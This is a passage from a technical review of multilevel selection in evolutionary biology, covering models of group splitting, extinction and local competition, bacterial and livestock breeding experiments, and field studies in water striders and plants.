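*Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2018) analyses a similar life cycle without assuming weak selection. There are two critical migration rates for an altruistic mutant that does worse than the others when it is the only mutant in its group but better in a group of its own kind. Above the higher rate, the mutant disappears. Below the lower rate, it has a chance of taking over completely, and between the two it typically either disappears or ends up coexisting with the original type. If everybody migrates, the life cycle becomes Wilson's trait-group model with random groups, in which such a mutant cannot spread. Altruists who cooperate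 only if enough members of their group cooperated in earlier rounds can tolerate fairly high migration and low relatedness.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that helping evolves by kin selection in Traulsen and Nowak's model, and that calling it a different mechanism only causes confusion. By their definition, kin selection operates whenever relatives interact, and groups that form by splitting consist of relatives. Their conclusion follows from this definition, but describing the model in terms of groups is not wrong, since both descriptions give the same threshold. Their more useful point is that helping does well in both life cycles because competition takes place between groups drawn from the whole population. If related neighbours compete for the same places instead, part or all of the benefit of helping is lost.

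### Which groups die

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, payoffs affect which groups split but not which groups die. Böttcher and Nagler (2016), in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, make the probability of dying inversely proportional to a group's average fitness, as might happen in wars or famines. Cooperative groups then have the same advantage twice, once in splitting and once in surviving. The term (b − c)(m − 1) in the derivation doubles, and the condition without migration becomes

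b/c > 1 + n/(2m − 3).

For ten groups of ten, the threshold falls from 2.25 to 1.59. Böttcher and Nagler report reductions of 50 to 80%, but their formula gives a reduction that large only if groups are large relative to the number of groups or if migration is heavy. Cooperation also withstands about twice as much migration. With ten groups of ten, no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation once μ reaches 80q in the original model, or 170q when extinction is selective.

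Selective death can also make differences in growth irrelevant. In one version of the model in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, cooperative groups are less likely to die but take longer to reach the size at which they split. If deaths are very rare, every group is full by the time one dies, so all are equally likely to split and replace it, and groups of cheaters gain no advantage from growing faster. If cooperation then lowers a group's risk of death by 10%, the number of cooperative groups is about 1.11 times as likely to rise as to fall.

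### Splitting as a source of variation

Both of these models keep the number of groups constant. *A dynamical model of two-level selection* (Simon, 2010) lets it vary. Individuals can migrate, and groups split and go extinct at their own rates, which can depend on their size and composition. *A large-population limit for a Markovian model of group-structured populations* (Puhalskii and Simon, 2019) proves that this random process approaches a deterministic equation when groups are large and numerous. The equation resembles the two-level replicator equation, except that groups divide into parts instead of copying themselves exactly.

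According to Puhalskii and Simon, numerical experiments by Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli (2013) and Simon and Pilosov (2016) showed that earlier models vastly underestimated group selection because they left out or misrepresented the births and deaths of groups. Such experiments show how strong selection between groups can be at given rates of splitting and extinction. They don't show how often real groups split or die out, which surely differs greatly between bacterial colonies and human tribes.

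Splitting matters partly because a daughter group can be more cooperative than its parent. If a group of ten cooperators and ten defectors divides at random into two groups of ten, there is about an 18% chance that one daughter group has at least seven cooperators. The effect is much weaker in large groups. The share of cooperators in a daughter group typically differs from the parent's by about 11 percentage points in this example, but by only about one point if the parent has 2,000 members.

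In 2024 Simon, Ispolatov and Doebeli examined what happens when splitting is more or less random than this. They used a scale, here called k, on which 1 means that each individual in effect tosses a coin to choose a daughter group. As long as k is small, the variance between the two daughter groups just after a split is proportional to k², so doubling k quadruples the variance on which selection between groups can act. The value of k would be 2 if individuals with similar traits moved in clumps of four, as families might. Random splitting by itself favours neither cooperators nor defectors, but it helps cooperation by renewing the differences between groups that selection within groups reduces.

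### When groups compete with their neighbours

In all of these models, a new group can replace any other group. Real groups more often compete with groups nearby, which are likely to resemble them because of common descent and migration. A similar problem was already known from models of individuals. If offspring stay near their parents, cooperators have cooperative neighbours to help them, but they also compete with those neighbours for space. In some models, the two effects cancel exactly. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, show that this cancellation can also occur, at least in part, with groups.

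Their model has m groups of n individuals arranged in a ring. At each step, one of three things happens: an individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a member of the same group, a group makes an exact copy of itself, or two individuals from neighbouring groups swap places. In competition within a group, cooperators have a payoff of 1 − c and defectors have a payoff of 1. A group's payoff is 1 plus b times its share of cooperators. So b is the advantage of an all-cooperator group over an all-defector group, whereas in the donation game that advantage would be b − c.

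Akdeniz and van Veelen compare two rules for where the copy of a group goes. Under local competition, it replaces one of the parent group's neighbours. Under global competition, every group is equally likely to die, and the groups between the gap and the parent move along to make room for the copy next to its parent. (Under both rules, the copy sometimes replaces the parent itself, with probability 1/m.)

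Suppose that individuals are as likely to die in competition within groups as in competition between them. If selection is weak, the conditions for cooperation under both rules then simplify to

b(r₀ − r_d) > c(1 − r₀).

Here r₀ is the average relatedness between members of the same group. When a cooperator's group is copied, r_d is the cooperator's average relatedness to the members of the group that the copy replaces. Both are relative to the whole population, in which average relatedness is zero. The average for r₀ includes each individual's relatedness to itself, so r₀ corresponds to F.

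The right-hand side is the loss within the group. A cooperator loses c, but its group-mates, which are related to it by r₀, gain the places its offspring would have taken. On the left-hand side, the cooperator's group gains b, which is worth r₀b because the group's members are related. But each extra copy of the group destroys another group, and r_d measures how much of that loss falls on the cooperator's relatives.

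Under global competition, the group destroyed is a random one. Then r_d is zero and the condition is r₀b > (1 − r₀)c, which has the same form as the condition from the Price split. Under local competition, r_d is close to r₁, the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. The table gives the values for 50 groups of ten when one event in ten is a swap:

| | Global competition | Local competition |
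|---|---|---|
| Relatedness within a group (r₀) | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Relatedness to the group replaced (r_d) | 0 | 0.71 |
| Weight on the benefit (r₀ − r_d) | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Weight on the cost (1 − r₀) | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Lowest b/c at which cooperation is favoured | 0.48 | 1.98 |

Local competition makes the members of a group more alike, which lowers the weight on the cost. But it also makes neighbouring groups more alike, which lowers the weight on the benefit much more. So for cooperation to evolve, the benefit has to be about four times as large as under global competition. Anyone who measured only r₀ would wrongly conclude that cooperation evolves more easily under local competition. This is a problem for estimates that rely on genetic differences between human groups.

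Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the threshold is higher under local competition whenever there are more than three groups. They find a similar gap in simulations with stronger selection. The gap disappears if migration becomes extremely common, because the whole population then mixes thoroughly between reproductive events.

It also disappears as migration approaches zero, even though neighbouring groups are then very alike. Nearly every group consists of a single type, and the cooperative groups form one unbroken block. When a cooperative group replaces another cooperative group, nothing changes. The outcome depends on how often a cooperative group replaces a defecting one compared with the reverse, and this ratio depends only on their payoffs, whichever rule applies. Local competition therefore slows the process without changing which type is likely to win. With some migration, groups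 differ in degree, and a fairly cooperative group loses much of its advantage because it often replaces groups that are nearly as cooperative.

A ring is a very simple arrangement, but the effect would probably also occur on a two-dimensional landscape, as Akdeniz and van Veelen expect, because nearby groups would still resemble one another. The size of the effect would depend on how far groups and individuals move.

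### Cooperation between groups that compete

Groups can also help or exploit one another. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, 2026) models individuals who play a Prisoner's Dilemma within their group, while the groups play another with their two neighbours on a ring. Each individual has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and a group's level is the average of its members' levels. A group's payoff is B times the average level of its two neighbours minus C times its own level, with B = 2.5 and C = 1 in most simulations. A group that cooperates more therefore lowers its own payoff and raises its neighbours' payoffs. Selection within groups works against cooperation, and so would selection between groups if they met at random.

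The simulations have 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals, which start with an average level of about one half. Groups split at random, and one daughter group stays in place while the other replaces a neighbour. Whether cooperation can survive depends on which groups split and which die:

| First step | Second step | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| A group with a high payoff splits | A random neighbour dies | Lost |
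| A group with a high payoff, or a random group, splits | The neighbour with the lower payoff dies | Can survive |
| A group with a low payoff dies | A random neighbour splits | Lost |
| A group with a low payoff, or a random group, dies | The neighbour with the higher payoff splits | Can survive |

Selection in the second step, between the two neighbours, is essential. Selection in the first step, across the whole population, is optional.

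We can see why at the border between a long block of fully cooperative groups and a long block of fully defecting ones. Deep inside the cooperative block, groups have a payoff of 1.5. The last cooperative group, which has a defecting neighbour, gets only 0.25. The first defecting group benefits from its cooperative neighbour and gets 1.25, while defecting groups further away get 0.

Suppose groups with high payoffs split and replace a random neighbour. The groups deep inside the cooperative block split most often, but they only replace other cooperative groups. At the border, the defecting group has the higher payoff, so it replaces its cooperative neighbour more often than it is replaced, and the border moves into the cooperative block. This is the cancellation effect again. In the simulations, cooperation disappeared under this rule even without selection inside groups.

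Now suppose a random group splits and replaces whichever neighbour has the lower payoff. If the last cooperative group splits, its cooperative neighbour has a payoff of 1.5 and its defecting neighbour has 1.25, so it replaces the defecting one. If the first defecting group splits, its cooperative neighbour has 0.25 and its defecting neighbour has 0, so it also replaces the defecting one. The border can therefore move only in the cooperators' favour. The outcome depends on the same comparisons if a random group dies and the neighbour with the higher payoff fills its place. In this simplified picture, cooperation spreads as long as B is more than twice C.

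Selection inside groups gradually turns cooperative groups into defecting ones. If this selection is weak, or if splitting is very random, average cooperation is highest when the group that splits is chosen at random. If it is stronger, cooperation is higher when groups with higher payoffs are moderately more likely to split. Letting groups die first generally gives slightly less cooperation, and in that case cooperation is always highest when the group that dies is chosen at random. Ispolatov and colleagues also tried a square grid of 2,500 groups, with B raised to 4.5 and very random splitting. Average cooperation was 0.59, and it fell to 0.51 when they doubled the strength of selection inside groups.

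These results differ from those of Akdeniz and van Veelen, for whom local competition is an obstacle, because the models differ in who benefits from a cooperative group. In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, the group itself benefits, so it gains most by competing with less cooperative groups. In the model of Ispolatov and colleagues, the group's neighbours benefit, so cooperative groups need to be near one another and would always lose in a well-mixed population. In both models, local replacement is bad for cooperation if the neighbour that dies is chosen without regard to its payoff.

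The simulations show that cooperation can survive this double disadvantage, but not how often it does so in nature. Some of the clearest examples use k = 5, which is like individuals with similar traits leaving a group of 100 in clumps of 25. To apply the results to a real species, a biologist would need to know whether a failing group's most successful neighbour usually takes its place.

### Populations without clear groups

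Bacteria in a biofilm and shrubs on dry land form patterns, but they often don't form separate groups. In 2022 Rutger Hermsen published a model whose rules don't include groups. Individuals live on a plane, where they move slowly, reproduce and die. Altruists reproduce more slowly but help everyone nearby, and all individuals compete with those around them for resources. If competition extends far enough beyond the range of this help, the population forms separate colonies in a hexagonal pattern.

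The colonies then behave much like the groups in other models. More altruistic colonies are denser, but individuals that help less spread within each colony until it collapses. A neighbouring colony splits and fills the gap, and more altruistic colonies are more likely to do so. Altruism evolves even if nobody is altruistic at the start, but not if the simulation moves everyone to a random position at each step.

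One could apply the Price split to these colonies, and Hermsen did. Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, developed an alternative that does not need them. Take a disc of radius d around every point of the plane. The discs overlap, and each individual belongs to a great many of them. If w is fitness divided by the population's average, the total effect of selection on a trait z is

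Cov(w, z) = E[Cov_disc(w, z)] + Cov(w_disc, z_disc).

The first term is local selection, the average covariance within discs. The second is selection among places, the covariance between a disc's average fitness w_disc and its average trait z_disc. Both terms weight each disc by the number of individuals it contains. The equation holds because the centres of the discs containing an individual cover the same area for every individual, so averaging over the discs counts everyone equally.

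If each of the two groups of a hundred occupied a small patch and the patches were far apart, a disc of intermediate size would contain one whole group or nothing. Local selection would then be −0.023 and selection among places +0.051. These are the two parts of the Price split divided by the mean fitness of 1.4. Local selection is zero when the discs are so small that they hold at most one individual, and it is the whole effect, +0.029, when they are very large. The decomposition by distance therefore gives a pair of numbers for every radius, instead of the single pair that the Price split gives for one set of groups.

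Doekes and Hermsen applied it to the first 3,200 generations of Hermsen's model, while altruism was increasing. In units of the range over which altruism works, competition extended over a distance of 4, and the centres of neighbouring colonies were 8.4 apart. The total effect of selection was positive, but local selection was negative up to a radius of about 4. Discs smaller than that mostly contained members of a single colony, in which less altruistic individuals did better. Larger discs included members of competing colonies, and local selection became positive. At a radius of about 8.4, it was close to the total, so the resemblance between colonies further apart made little difference.

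The rate at which local selection changes with d shows how much each distance contributes. This rate is negative only up to about d = 0.5, well inside a single colony. Beyond that distance, individuals in different parts of a colony receive different amounts of help, and the more altruistic parts do better. The Price split cannot show this, because it combines everything inside a colony into one within-group term. That term would correctly show that selection inside colonies opposes altruism, but not that clustering inside them already favours it.

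The method is also useful where a population has no clear groups. Doekes and Hermsen simulated a disease that spreads between neighbours on a grid, where waves of infection follow patches of healthy hosts. These patches constantly move and change shape, so dividing the population into fixed groups would be arbitrary. In a well-mixed population, the pathogen becomes ever more transmissible. On the grid, highly transmissible strains use up the hosts around them, and transmissibility settles at an intermediate value. While transmissibility was rising from a low starting value, selection over distances below about five grid squares favoured higher transmissibility, and selection over greater distances favoured lower transmissibility. When Doekes and Hermsen varied how fast healthy hosts reproduced, the distance at which selection changed direction was proportional to the size of the patches.

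Like the Price split, the decomposition by distance does not reliably identify causes, because selection among places can be positive even for a trait, such as sharp eyesight, that affects only its owner. The method also requires data on the position, trait and number of offspring of many individuals, especially when selection is weak. Simulations provide these data easily, but Doekes and Hermsen leave open whether experiments and field studies can.

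## Laboratory experiments on selection within and between groups

Experiments with bacteria in small separate cultures can measure how a group's composition affects its growth and how fast the proportion of cooperators falls within it, both of which the models assume. The experimenter decides how many cells of each type go into each culture and can count them again at the end. This comes close to a simulation's record of every individual's trait and number of offspring, which few biologists can obtain in the wild.

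### A shared signal against an antibiotic

In *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009) built two strains of *E. coli*. Producers release a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Nonproducers have the same resistance gene but don't make the molecule, so they depend on nearby producers for it. Producers also make a green fluorescent protein, so a machine can count the two types cell by cell.

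Nonproducers alone grew slowly in the antibiotic. They grew faster when Chuang and colleagues added either liquid in which producers had been living or a synthetic version of the molecule. This is direct evidence of a group effect, because the cells were the same type in both cases and only their surroundings differed.

In each of 21 trials, the experimenters prepared 12 mixtures containing from 0% to 100% producers. They let the mixtures grow without antibiotic, then diluted them a hundredfold into medium containing the antibiotic. Over the next 12 to 13 hours, nonproducers multiplied faster than producers in every mixture that contained both. But mixtures with more producers grew much larger, and the correlation between a mixture's initial share of producers and its final size was 0.988. Part of the producers' disadvantage may come from making the fluorescent protein, which has nothing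 to do with cooperation.

The experimenters then pooled equal volumes of the ten mixtures that contained both types. In the 19 trials where they measured the pool, the producers' share had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They had set the variance between groups themselves by preparing mixtures with about 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% producers, plus one with 95%. If the mixtures matched these targets, F was about 0.32, slightly less than the 0.36 in the two groups of a hundred.

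For each mixture, the Price split requires only the initial share of producers, the change in that share, and the mixture's growth. Chuang and colleagues used these measurements to correctly predict that producers would increase in the pools. Because the Price equation is an identity, this agreement checks the measurements, not the equation. The biological finding is that composition affected growth strongly enough to outweigh the producers' losses within the mixtures.

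That finding depends on when the experimenter ends the growth period. If the cultures grow to their maximum size, a mixture with 20% producers ends up about as large as one with 80%, and the between-group part disappears. *Pseudomonas putida* behaves similarly with a natural public good, a molecule that collects scarce iron. *Interactions mediated by a public good transiently increase cooperativity* found that populations with more of this molecule grew faster, but the benefit shrank as the molecule accumulated and vanished once iron no longer limited growth. The producers' overall share therefore rose only temporarily.

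### Letting chance create the differences

The earlier trials used mixtures chosen by hand, so they did not show whether a natural process could create enough variance. Chuang and colleagues therefore diluted a half-and-half mixture so strongly that each of 288 wells received only a few cells at random. The number of founders per well followed a Poisson distribution. As in the earlier trials, the cells multiplied without the antibiotic before the experimenters exposed them to it.

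In random groups of n founders, F is 1/n. Averaged over the occupied wells, F is about 0.51 for a mean of 2.4 founders per well, but only 0.055 for a mean of 19.2. Producers increased overall when the mean was small enough. In a further experiment with an average of two to three founders per well, producers rose from 10% to more than 95% of the population over five rounds of dilution, growth and pooling.

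This is consistent with the result that strong altruism cannot spread in groups that form at random. The founders met at random but then multiplied, so by the time the antibiotic arrived, most cells in a well had many close relatives there. As with the brain worm, we can also count founders instead of cells. A producer that lands in a nearly empty well supplies the molecule mainly to its own descendants, so producing can increase the number of descendants it leaves, even though each cell would do better if it did not make the molecule itself.

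### Cells that burst

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, used a similar design in which cooperating harms the cell much more. Their cooperators are *E. coli* cells that burst when they are exposed to an antibiotic, releasing an enzyme that breaks it down. A few survive and can regrow once the antibiotic concentration is low enough. Cheaters have no self-destruct mechanism and make no enzyme, though the antibiotic kills some of them too.

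Cooperators alone in a well recover and fill it, while cheaters alone remain at very low numbers. In a mixed well, the cooperators' enzyme removes the antibiotic, but the cheaters start growing again sooner and take over almost completely.

To predict the outcome, Wen and colleagues assumed that mixed wells produce only cheaters, that cheaters on their own produce nothing, and that every other well has the same yield. The cooperators' new share is then the fraction of surviving wells that contain no cheaters. With an average of λ founders per well (this λ is unrelated to the strength of between-group selection) and an initial share R of cooperators, the cheaters in a well average λ(1 − R). The Poisson distribution gives the chance of having none, so

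R′ = e^(−λ(1 − R)).

Cooperators increase if R′ is greater than R. If they start at 50%, this requires λ to be below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The article gives this threshold as approximately 1.5.

A robot distributed diluted cells over two 384-well plates, let them grow for 48 hours, and then diluted every occupied well to the same density before adding the antibiotic. Equalizing the densities matters because a culture that starts from one cell may begin growing much later than its neighbours. After another 44 hours, the robot pooled equal volumes from the wells. Cooperators gained when the mean number of founders per well was below about 1.5 and lost when it was higher, close to the prediction. They also persisted over several rounds.

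Wen and colleagues calculated the Price terms from the idealised yields instead of measuring them well by well. They gave fitness 0 to wells with only cheaters and 1 to all others. For an initial share of 50%, counting only occupied wells, this rule gives:

| Mean founders per well | Between-group part | Within-group part | Cooperators after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.189 | −0.122 | 60.7% |
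| 1.39 | +0.167 | −0.167 | 50.0% |
| 2 | +0.134 | −0.231 | 36.8% |
| 3 | +0.091 | −0.318 | 22.3% |

At the threshold, a third of the occupied wells contain only cooperators, a third only cheaters and a third both. In the mixed wells, cooperators fall from an average of half the cells to none, so the within-group part is −0.167. With more founders, more wells are mixed, so this loss grows and the differences between wells shrink. The experiment supports the claim that the two parts balance at the threshold, but it does not measure them separately.

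The threshold also depends on how common cooperators are. Under the idealised rule, they increase from 10% of the population if there are fewer than 2.56 founders on average, but from 90% only if there are fewer than 1.05. With an average of two founders, they would settle at about 20%. This assumes that even a mixed well gets enough enzyme to recover, which in the experiments required more than about 30% cooperators in the well.

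A stronger dose of antibiotic helped the cooperators. Wells with only cooperators still recovered fully, but mixed wells produced less enzyme, so fewer cheaters grew in them. With two founders per well, cooperators gained once the dose was high enough. By the same calculation as before, they gain when a mixed well yields less than 58% as many cells as a well with only cooperators.

Wen and colleagues present their result as an extension of group selection theory, which they say could not previously explain such extreme altruism. Their experiment is more novel than the principle behind it. At the threshold, 69% of the wells with only cooperators are founded by a single cell, so a cell that bursts there saves its own clones. Hamilton's rule and the theory of periodically mixing groups both allow altruism under these conditions, and Wen and colleagues themselves conclude that the result is consistent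 with classic group selection theory.

### Breeding from whole groups

In the bacterial experiments, a group's growth determined how much it contributed to the next round. Other experimenters have chosen which groups reproduce, as a farmer chooses which animals to breed.

Michael Wade selected among populations of flour beetles in the 1970s. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, lists this as the first experimental study of group selection. Wade bred from the populations with the most beetles in one set of lines and from those with the fewest in another. After nine rounds of selection, populations averaged 178 beetles in the first set and 20 in the second, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that the original groups formed at random and that selecting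 individuals had no such effect.

Part of the explanation is cannibalism. *Experimental evolution in Heterandria formosa, a livebearing fish* notes that population size in these beetles evolved through larvae eating eggs. A larva gains food by eating an egg, but its population loses a potential member. Selecting large populations therefore favours beetles that eat fewer eggs, even if cannibals do better than their neighbours within each population.

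It also helped that Wade founded each new population from a single parent population. This preserved the differences between populations and let them build up over several generations, as in the two-level replicator equation, where groups copy themselves. Many early models assumed that the selected groups would pool their members and that new groups would form at random from the pool.

In 1985, Goodnight selected on leaf area both among and within populations of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant. Each population had 16 plants, and each treatment had nine populations. He kept the three populations with the highest average leaf area, the three with the lowest, or three at random. Within each of these, he kept eight plants, chosen in one of the same three ways. Combining the three choices at each level gave nine treatments, so he could measure the effect of selection at one level when selection at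 the other acted in the same direction, in the opposite direction or not at all. Leaf area responded to selection among populations but not to selection among individuals.

Goodnight kept two beetle species together and selected whole communities for the population size or emigration rate of one species. The communities responded, but the differences between selected lines disappeared when he raised each species alone. When he paired each selected species with an unselected strain of the other, the differences in emigration rate returned but those in population size did not. The response in population size therefore required selected beetles of both species together. Community selection can act on such a combination, which is not possible when selecting individuals within one species.

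Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies, all with a significant response to group selection, and notes that the responses were larger than classical models suggest. This agreement is impressive, but eight of the twelve studies used the same species of beetle, and a list of published studies may leave out failures. Also, leaf area acts as an altruistic trait only in treatments where the two levels of selection oppose each other.

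### Hens in shared cages

The most striking changes came from poultry. Hens in crowded cages peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes a breeding programme that started in 1982 with White Leghorns. Each sire family, meaning the offspring of one cock, lived together in a cage of nine birds, and Muir bred from or rejected the family as a whole. Within four generations the results changed dramatically:

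| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived per year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Hens survived roughly twice as many days, and their daily rate of laying rose by about 31%, so most of the additional eggs came from longer survival. Mortality in generation 6 was close to the 9.1% among unselected hens in single cages, where no other bird could attack them.

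Those unselected hens show how well the selected ones did, but not what would have happened in shared cages without selection, so some of the improvement between generations could in principle have come from better conditions. A line selected on individual performance from the same base population provides a more useful comparison. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, recall that survival and egg production fell in that line, with extensive feather pecking and cannibalism. Selecting the best individual layers evidently favoured birds that did well at their cage-mates' expense.

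### Related and unrelated quail

Muir's cages contained families, so his experiment does not separate the effect of choosing groups from that of relatedness. The quail experiment changed who lived together while keeping the selection procedure the same. Each cage held 16 birds, either all from the same sire family or all from different ones. In both treatments, the experimenters selected for weight at 43 days, using a standard breeding formula that combines a bird's own record with those of its relatives. They recorded a weight of zero for birds that died before weighing.

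Weight rose by 1.30 grams per breeding step in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones, where the increase was not distinguishable from zero. Mortality was also lower in the family cages (6.6% versus 8.5%). However, housing relatives together made cage-mates more alike genetically and also made the cage's performance count in the formula, because a bird's relatives were now its cage-mates. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of relatedness and some selection on groups.

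The estimated genetic effects explain why the mixed cages did so badly. A quail's genes affect its own weight, with a variance of 24.6, and the weight of each cage-mate, with a variance of 1.04. The covariance between these effects is −1.2, so birds with genes for growing heavy tend to reduce their cage-mates' weight. Selecting heavy individuals from cages of unrelated birds makes use of the variance of 24.6, but the covariance subtracts 1.2 for each of the 15 cage-mates. This leaves 6.6, so harm to cage-mates cancels nearly three quarters of the potential gain.

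Adding up a bird's effects on the whole cage gives a very different figure. Their variance is

24.6 − 2 × 15 × 1.2 + 15² × 1.04 = 222.6,

which is larger than the variance of about 165 in the weights themselves when cage-mates are unrelated. The small effects on each cage-mate add up, and group selection can use them. This also explains how the hens' initial response could exceed the difference between the selected parents and the rest, which would be impossible if genes affected only their owners. Muir and colleagues predicted gains of 1.8 and 0.1 grams for the two kinds of cage, neither significantly different from what they observed. The unexpectedly large responses that Goodnight describes therefore do not require a new theory of selection, at least in quail. They require a model that includes the effects of genes on other individuals.

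### Conditions the experimenter chooses

In the wild, a group with many cooperators may grow faster because it lives in a better place. Chuang and colleagues ruled this out by growing mixtures that differed only in composition under identical conditions. Random dilution does much the same, since chance decides which founders share a well. The differences in composition therefore caused the differences in growth in these experiments, and adding the missing molecule showed how.

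This control does not show whether the Price split or contextual analysis divides the change correctly, because both apply to the same cultures. The answer may depend on the stage of growth. While nutrients are plentiful, one cell's growth takes little from the others, as contextual analysis assumes, but in a full culture cells compete for a fixed supply of nutrients, as the Price split assumes. An experimenter could test this by varying the nutrients while keeping the composition and the supply of the molecule the same.

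The experiments with beetles and hens show that the groups differed in ways their descendants inherited, because selection on groups produces a response only when such differences exist. Since the experimenter imposed the selection, the response doesn't show how often groups in nature die out or found new ones because of those differences. Goodnight, for example, discarded six of every nine *Arabidopsis* populations in each generation, and his results are not evidence that wild populations disappear at that rate.

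Migration could also change the outcome. The bacterial wells exchanged no cells until the experimenters pooled them. Under Wen and colleagues' idealised rule, cooperators that start at 50% with an average of one founder per well rise to 60.7%. If one extra cheater arrived early for every five wells, cooperators would instead end at 49.7%. Natural colonies may also last longer than the 12 hours that favoured Chuang's producers, or start from more founders than the two or three that made the wells differ.

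According to Muir and colleagues, conditions favour group selection most when migration is low, groups are small, members are close relatives and whole groups go extinct. They acknowledge that most biologists consider this combination rare, but suggest that effective multilevel selection may be common in nature, because in their calculations even a small weight on the group produces much of the possible response. In groups of half-siblings, a 20% weight on the group works nearly as well as selecting entirely on groups. This result is useful to breeders, who can choose the weight, but applying it to a wild population would first require measuring how strongly survival and reproduction depend on the group and how often individuals move between groups.

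## Field measurements in animals and human societies

Biologists don't assign individuals to groups in the wild, so they have to estimate the group's effect from existing differences. Many use contextual analysis. *Plant cooperation* explains that, for a trait that helps others, the slope on an individual's own trait estimates the effect on the helper, and the slope on its group's average estimates the effect on the rest of the group. Altruism should therefore produce a negative individual slope and a positive group slope.

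### Aggressive males in pools of water striders

Male aggression in water striders has the opposite pattern. Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, caught striders in a Pennsylvania creek and studied them in laboratory pools. They scored each male's aggression mainly by how often he lunged at or jumped onto other striders. They then put five males and five females in each of six pools, so that the males in three of the pools were more aggressive on average.

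Over the next three weeks, females laid almost the same number of eggs in the aggressive pools (1,069) as in the others (1,058). But only 57% of the eggs hatched in the aggressive pools, compared with 80% in the others. Egg-laying fell by 40% in the aggressive pools and by 6% in the others. Eldakar and Gallup combined egg-laying, hatching and the survival of the young, and estimated that the aggressive pools would produce 32 new adults and the others 102. Each set of three pools had started with 30 adults, so the adults in the aggressive pools would barely replace themselves.

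Eldakar and Gallup estimated a male's fitness by multiplying his share of the matings in his pool by the pool's output. Fitness rose with a male's own aggression (slope +0.39) and fell with his pool's average aggression (slope −0.49), with all quantities measured in standard deviations. Across the six pools, the two effects roughly offset each other, and males of intermediate aggression did best.

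The group slope probably reflects competition among males as well as harm to females. Males in a pool compete for shares of its matings, so a male of given aggression gets a smaller share when his rivals are more aggressive, even if the pool produces just as many young. Contextual analysis has this problem under soft selection. The threefold difference in output is better evidence that aggression harms the group. Eldakar and Gallup gave all the pools the same kind of food and kept them in similar conditions, so habitat is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But there were only six pools, and the aggressive males may have differed from the others in size or health.

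The experimenters also chose which males lived together. In their earlier experiments, striders could move between pools, and females avoided aggressive males, which made the groups differ more and strengthened selection against aggression. But because the females kept moving, it was hard to tell which group had affected their eggs, so those experiments measured only mating success.

### Plants and their neighbours

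Plants cannot leave their neighbours, which makes them easier to study in the wild. Stevens, Goodnight and Kalisz (1995), in *Multilevel Selection in Natural Populations of Impatiens capensis*, describe their study of jewelweed as the first to separate individual from group selection on traits in a natural population. They studied survival for two years and seed production for one. Jewelweed has open flowers, which other plants can pollinate, and closed flowers, which fertilise themselves. For survival and for seeds from closed flowers, individual and group selection acted in opposite directions. For seeds from open flowers, they detected only individual selection. Donohue (2004), in *Density-Dependent Multilevel Selection in the Great Lakes Sea Rocket*, adds that selection on jewelweed size was about equally strong at both levels.

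Differences in soil can produce a false group effect in a contextual analysis. Suppose that plants have no effect on one another but grow larger and produce more seed where the soil is better. Let h be the quality of a group's soil, and let a plant's fitness equal h and its size equal h plus some individual variation. In a large group this variation averages out, so the group's average size is h. Contextual analysis then gives an individual slope of 0 and a group slope of 1. Holding a plant's own size fixed does not remove the false effect, because the group's average size reflects soil quality more accurately than the plant's own size.

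Donohue reduced this problem by planting groups on a beach at the Indiana Dunes. The plants were sea rockets, annuals that grow on the shores of the Great Lakes. They came from the seeds of 29 mother plants, with three plots for the offspring of each mother. In every plot, four seedlings grew alone, eight grew together in two short rows, and 20 grew in a tight clump. The table gives the slopes of fitness, measured by fruit production, with standard errors in brackets:

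| | Alone | Eight together | Twenty together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants analysed | 116 | 296 | 745 |
| Own height | +0.62 (2.29) | −1.52 (0.71) | −3.10 (1.87) |
| Own stem mass | +3.12 (2.03) | +3.59 (0.84) | +5.73 (2.39) |
| Group's average height | −0.76 (2.25) | +2.11 (0.61) | +0.30 (1.00) |
| Group's average stem mass | +1.14 (1.72) | −1.81 (0.57) | −0.31 (0.82) |

A slope of 3.59 means that a plant one standard deviation heavier than another produces more fruit, and the difference is 3.59 times the average plant's production. The slopes are this large because many plants produced no fruit and a few produced a great deal.

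In the groups of eight, heavy plants did well but plants with heavy neighbours did badly. Tall plants produced less fruit than short ones of the same mass, but plants with tall neighbours produced more. This is the pattern we would expect if height were altruistic. Donohue suggests that neighbours may affect a plant's exposure to wind or the stability of the sand, but the experiment did not test this.

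Among the groups of eight, those with heavier plants produced more fruit (rank correlation 0.59), so the Price split would almost certainly show selection between groups favouring heavy stems, whereas contextual analysis shows group selection against them.

Since every plot contained all three arrangements, Donohue could subtract the effect of each location on fruit production and repeat the analysis. The slopes for the groups of eight hardly changed. Among the plants that grew alone and the groups of 20, taller sets of plants produced more fruit (a correlation of 0.69 in both cases), but these correlations were no longer significant after this correction. Good soil would also make heavy groups more fertile, so it would tend to hide the harm done by heavy neighbours.

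The solitary plants provided another check on the method. They were too far apart to interact much, so a group effect among them would have indicated a problem. Donohue found none, but the standard errors for the solitary plants were about as large as the group effects in the groups of eight, so the test could easily have missed a false effect of that size.

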